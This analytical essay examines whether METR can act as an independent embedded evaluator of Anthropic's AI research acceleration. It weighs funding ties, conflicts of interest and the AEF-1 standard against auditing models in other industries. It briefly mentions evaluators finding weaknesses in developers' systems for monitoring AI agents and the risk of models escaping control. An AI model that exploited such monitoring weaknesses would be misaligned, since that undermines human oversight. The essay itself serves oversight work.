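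On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table describing what was missing. When readers can see less of an evaluator's evidence, they have a greater need to know that the evaluator is honest and independent.

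Anthropic took on embedded evaluators voluntarily, and no law requires it to keep them. It had dropped another voluntary commitment, its pledge to pause development, in February. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation include embedded evaluators. Such a law could prevent companies from ending the arrangement on their own.

### The case against METR

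Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges begins with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to refuse the job by that standard, but the essay doesn't say which METR staff have such a history.

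Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges guesses that only a tiny fraction of the 35 directly evaluate models. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, though some may do other research.

Anthropic also has power over its evaluators. A bank can't throw out its government supervisor, but METR's staff know that Anthropic can ask them to leave if they "don't play nice", so evaluators who want to return have a reason to be gentle. Gyges considers this the least of the problems, but it may be the most serious, because it would remain even if METR hired a thousand people who had never met anyone at Anthropic.

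Gyges goes further and calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors "a malicious lie". The comparison is misleading, since Amodei can choose his supervisors and banks can't, but calling it a lie requires knowing what Amodei believes. He may believe it, since people often overestimate the independence of colleagues they respect. Gyges also blames METR for not correcting the record. METR had corrected it once before, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability" and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. Since then it has taken on work that looks much more like auditing.

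*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Ajeya Cotra, whose case for publishing evidence appears earlier, was one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach. She is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Joe Benton, who had publicly backed Jacob Coxon's account of the AI companies, left Anthropic to work at METR.

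AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. They have a point, since an evaluator with no ties to the industry might not know where to look. Anthropic's own criteria include both expertise and independence. Close ties are harder to avoid in a small field, but they are just as much of a problem.

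### Following the money

METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, so the accusation that they fund it is wrong if it means cash. METR also says that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its earlier rule was less strict. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that it was open to such donations if they came from less senior staff and made up under half of its funding. METR's supporters include The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office.

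AI companies give METR "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and thinks METR's could be worth millions of dollars. METR would find it hard to study a model without access to it, so some free use is unavoidable. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which would become more expensive if a company withdrew them.

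Some of METR's donations also come indirectly from people with a stake in Anthropic. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Gyges traces another $10 million to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which got the money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

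Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving knew the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026. If that total includes the RAND grant, the grant makes up about 14% of it, which METR would miss but is too small to give the funder control. Redwood Research, METR's partner in the Hugging Face investigation, appears to depend more heavily on Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public.

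### From shared interests to a plot

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the ties among AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI. He found that billionaires invest in the companies and fund the charities, that the charities fund the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

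One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI, worked for a charity that funds AI safety, and now runs Guidelight, an evaluator. These ties are documented, but it's hard to tell which way they would bias him, because former employees can be a company's harshest critics as well as its friends. Hedley urged OpenAI's executives in 2017 to avert an arms race, and he left with a story that embarrassed them.

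Bak-Coleman says that his argument concerns the structure rather than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to see the evaluators as independent. Kevin Bass made the conspiratorial version of the argument on X in September (Bass, 2026). He starts from much the same facts, adds that Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic stock worth more than $7.7 billion, and concludes that METR "cannot afford to disrupt that growth" and is "on Anthropic's payroll".

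The payroll claim is false as stated, and the rest is an inference about motive. The shared funders give METR's staff a possible reason to protect Anthropic. To show that they act on it, a critic would need further evidence, such as a draft that METR softened after a donor complained, or findings that consistently favor Anthropic over OpenAI.

METR's published reviews are evidence against the inference. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. It criticized Anthropic for relying on a small, badly framed staff survey and for counting a missing answer as a "no". In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had passed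 the company's early warning threshold in July.

METR also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, which only someone who could read both could have noticed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version, the company added that it might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the result with Amodei's calls to slow down.

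How much this criticism should reassure a suspicious listener depends on how often an evaluator that protects the developer would publish it. Suppose a listener is 70% sure that METR protects Anthropic, and thinks a protective evaluator would publish criticism like this 20% of the time and an independent one 60% of the time. Seeing the criticism lowers the listener's suspicion to 44%. But a protective evaluator might often publish moderate criticism to look independent. If the listener thinks it would do so 50% of the time, suspicion falls only to 66%.

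There is some reason to take that second listener seriously. In both reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. The finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research also supports a concern Amodei had already raised. If METR had judged a model too dangerous to release when Anthropic wanted to release it, that would be much stronger evidence of independence. But it may be that no model has deserved that verdict.

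Bass's theory has no such test, because he also argues that frightening findings help Anthropic by generating hype and preparing the way for regulation. Under his theory, a mild report from METR would be evidence that METR protects Anthropic, and an alarming one would be evidence that METR advertises for it.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to define independence. In an open letter on embedded evaluators, it asks AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including specific ones listed in a checklist.

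Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for gaps in AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, using an invented case. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator that their father's charity also funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

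The easiest gap to fix is in the checklist's question about employment, which covers staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors" but not those who have just left such a job or are about to take one. Conflict-of-interest policies in science normally cover the previous several years. The journal PNAS, for instance, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. One person who worked on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the AEF-1 question. METR disclosed the talks anyway, but the experiments on advisers with a conflict of interest suggest that readers who learn of a conflict often discount the advice too little.

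An evaluator's ties to a rival company can also create a conflict. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, medical guideline panels are stricter about similar ties, letting members with a financial link to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on recommendations that affect it.

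Bak-Coleman's other complaints are that AEF-1 is lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, lets donors keep stakes in AI companies without disclosing them, and can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. A longer checklist would fix the first two but not the third, because the hope exists whenever the company decides whom to invite.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a broader test. Staff should write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test could catch the job offer, the sister and the father's charity, but METR applies it to itself, and people are poor judges of how they look to strangers. METR could check its judgment by showing the details to a few hundred randomly chosen people and asking them the same question.

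### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing an auditor's incentives makes audits more truthful comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

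The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison. The experiment lasted two years. In the new system:

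- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

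The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut their pollution. Truthful audits presumably made the regulator's threats more believable. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random re-checks were probably important, because they make repeated lying risky. If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being re-checked, an auditor's chance of getting away with faking falls from 80% for one reading to 11% for ten.

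AI evaluators have a harder job than Gujarat's auditors. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the particles from a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model might escape human control, so a second evaluator's different answer doesn't necessarily show that the first one lied. The method should transfer better to narrower questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran. EconoTimes cites Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, as saying that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

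Regulators can also look for the clustering that exposed the Gujarat auditors. A single result just below a threshold, like Anthropic's 1.97, means little, but many such results from different models and companies would be a warning sign.

### Accountants, nuclear inspectors and aircraft engineers

American accountants had a conflict much like the Gujarat auditors'. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. The next year Enron collapsed after years of hiding debts that Andersen had failed to challenge. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act also moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent board members and set up a public board to inspect audit firms. It barred a firm from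 auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief had worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

Companies still pay their auditors, and the quality of the audits is mixed. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined from 2023, although they deliberately pick risky ones. Without these inspections, nobody would know about the failures.

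Accenture's role at Anthropic is uncomfortably close to Andersen's at Enron. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A bad evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. An American accounting firm in this position would generally have to give up either the partnership or the audit.

Nuclear power is a closer model for embedding evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. They can go almost anywhere on the site without warning, may not own shares in the companies they inspect, and normally move on after at most seven years so that they don't grow too friendly with the staff. A plant may employ several hundred people, so METR's six employees at Anthropic are not an unreasonably small team by comparison.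 But the NRC's inspectors have thousands of colleagues to call on, and the NRC can shut a plant down.

Even this system has failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The resident inspectors had missed it. The NRC had also let the plant postpone a check that would have found the damage sooner, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner expense. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei took as his model, have a similar weakness. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he reported that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. Inspectors' judgement can be compromised even when government employment makes their jobs secure.

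Inspectors who work for the company they inspect can come under pressure, as the 737 MAX shows. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration said they perceived potential undue pressure. METR's staff are better protected because METR pays them and decides whether to promote them, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic loses some of that protection.

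### Who chooses, who pays and who re-checks

The table compares Anthropic's two main arrangements with those in other industries.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, plus free tokens from AI companies | METR for conclusions, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Nobody announced |
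| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | No settled standard | Nobody announced |
| Auditors of US public companies | Independent board members | The company | The auditor, who signs a public opinion | A public board |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The NRC | The NRC, mostly from fees on the industry | The NRC | NRC managers and an inspector general |
| Gujarat's new system | A lottery | A central pool | The auditor reports to the regulator | Engineers, for a random 20% of readings |

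METR does well on pay and fairly well on publication, but Anthropic chose it and can end the arrangement. Accenture does worse on pay and no better on selection. Laws fill some of these gaps, since Illinois's audits will be compulsory and the European Commission can appoint its own experts. The White House accord adds little independence because its auditors report to the company's own board.

Money is probably the easiest problem to solve. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year, which a public body could distribute to evaluators without consulting the developer about which ones to fund. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, and the levy would meet this concern too. Refusing all payment from AI companies, as METR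 does, leaves evaluators dependent on donors, some of whom own shares in the same companies.

Selecting an evaluator is harder because so few organisations can do the work. A regulator could choose one at random from an approved list, as in Gujarat, which would stop a company from picking its favourite. But several organisations on such a list today would share funders and have staff from the same former employers, and random selection would not reassure someone who suspects everyone on the list.

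Having a second team re-check evaluators' findings would be useful straight away. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about it. A second team with the same access could analyse part of that evidence without seeing METR's answer, and publish whether it agreed. Evaluators have already found a good deal in three-week visits. According to METR, one of its staff discovered several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents in March, and a joint team from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI later in the year.

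Someone who thinks that METR and Anthropic are colluding learns almost nothing from their agreement, and needs a reviewer from outside their circle. Critics of the industry are well placed to fill that role, because few people suspect them of favouring Anthropic. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they might also exaggerate them or steal ideas. Some observers also doubt that such fierce competitors would agree to the arrangement.

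An academic critic would pose less of a commercial threat. Anthropic could let someone like Bak-Coleman nominate a technically qualified reviewer, who would sign the same confidentiality terms as METR and could publish a dissent. The reviewer would see the redacted evidence, and the public would learn whether an opponent had reached the same conclusion. METR can start addressing its own conflicts of interest without Anthropic's permission. Gyges has suggested that it hire an accounting firm to review them publicly, and METR could let its critics choose the firm.
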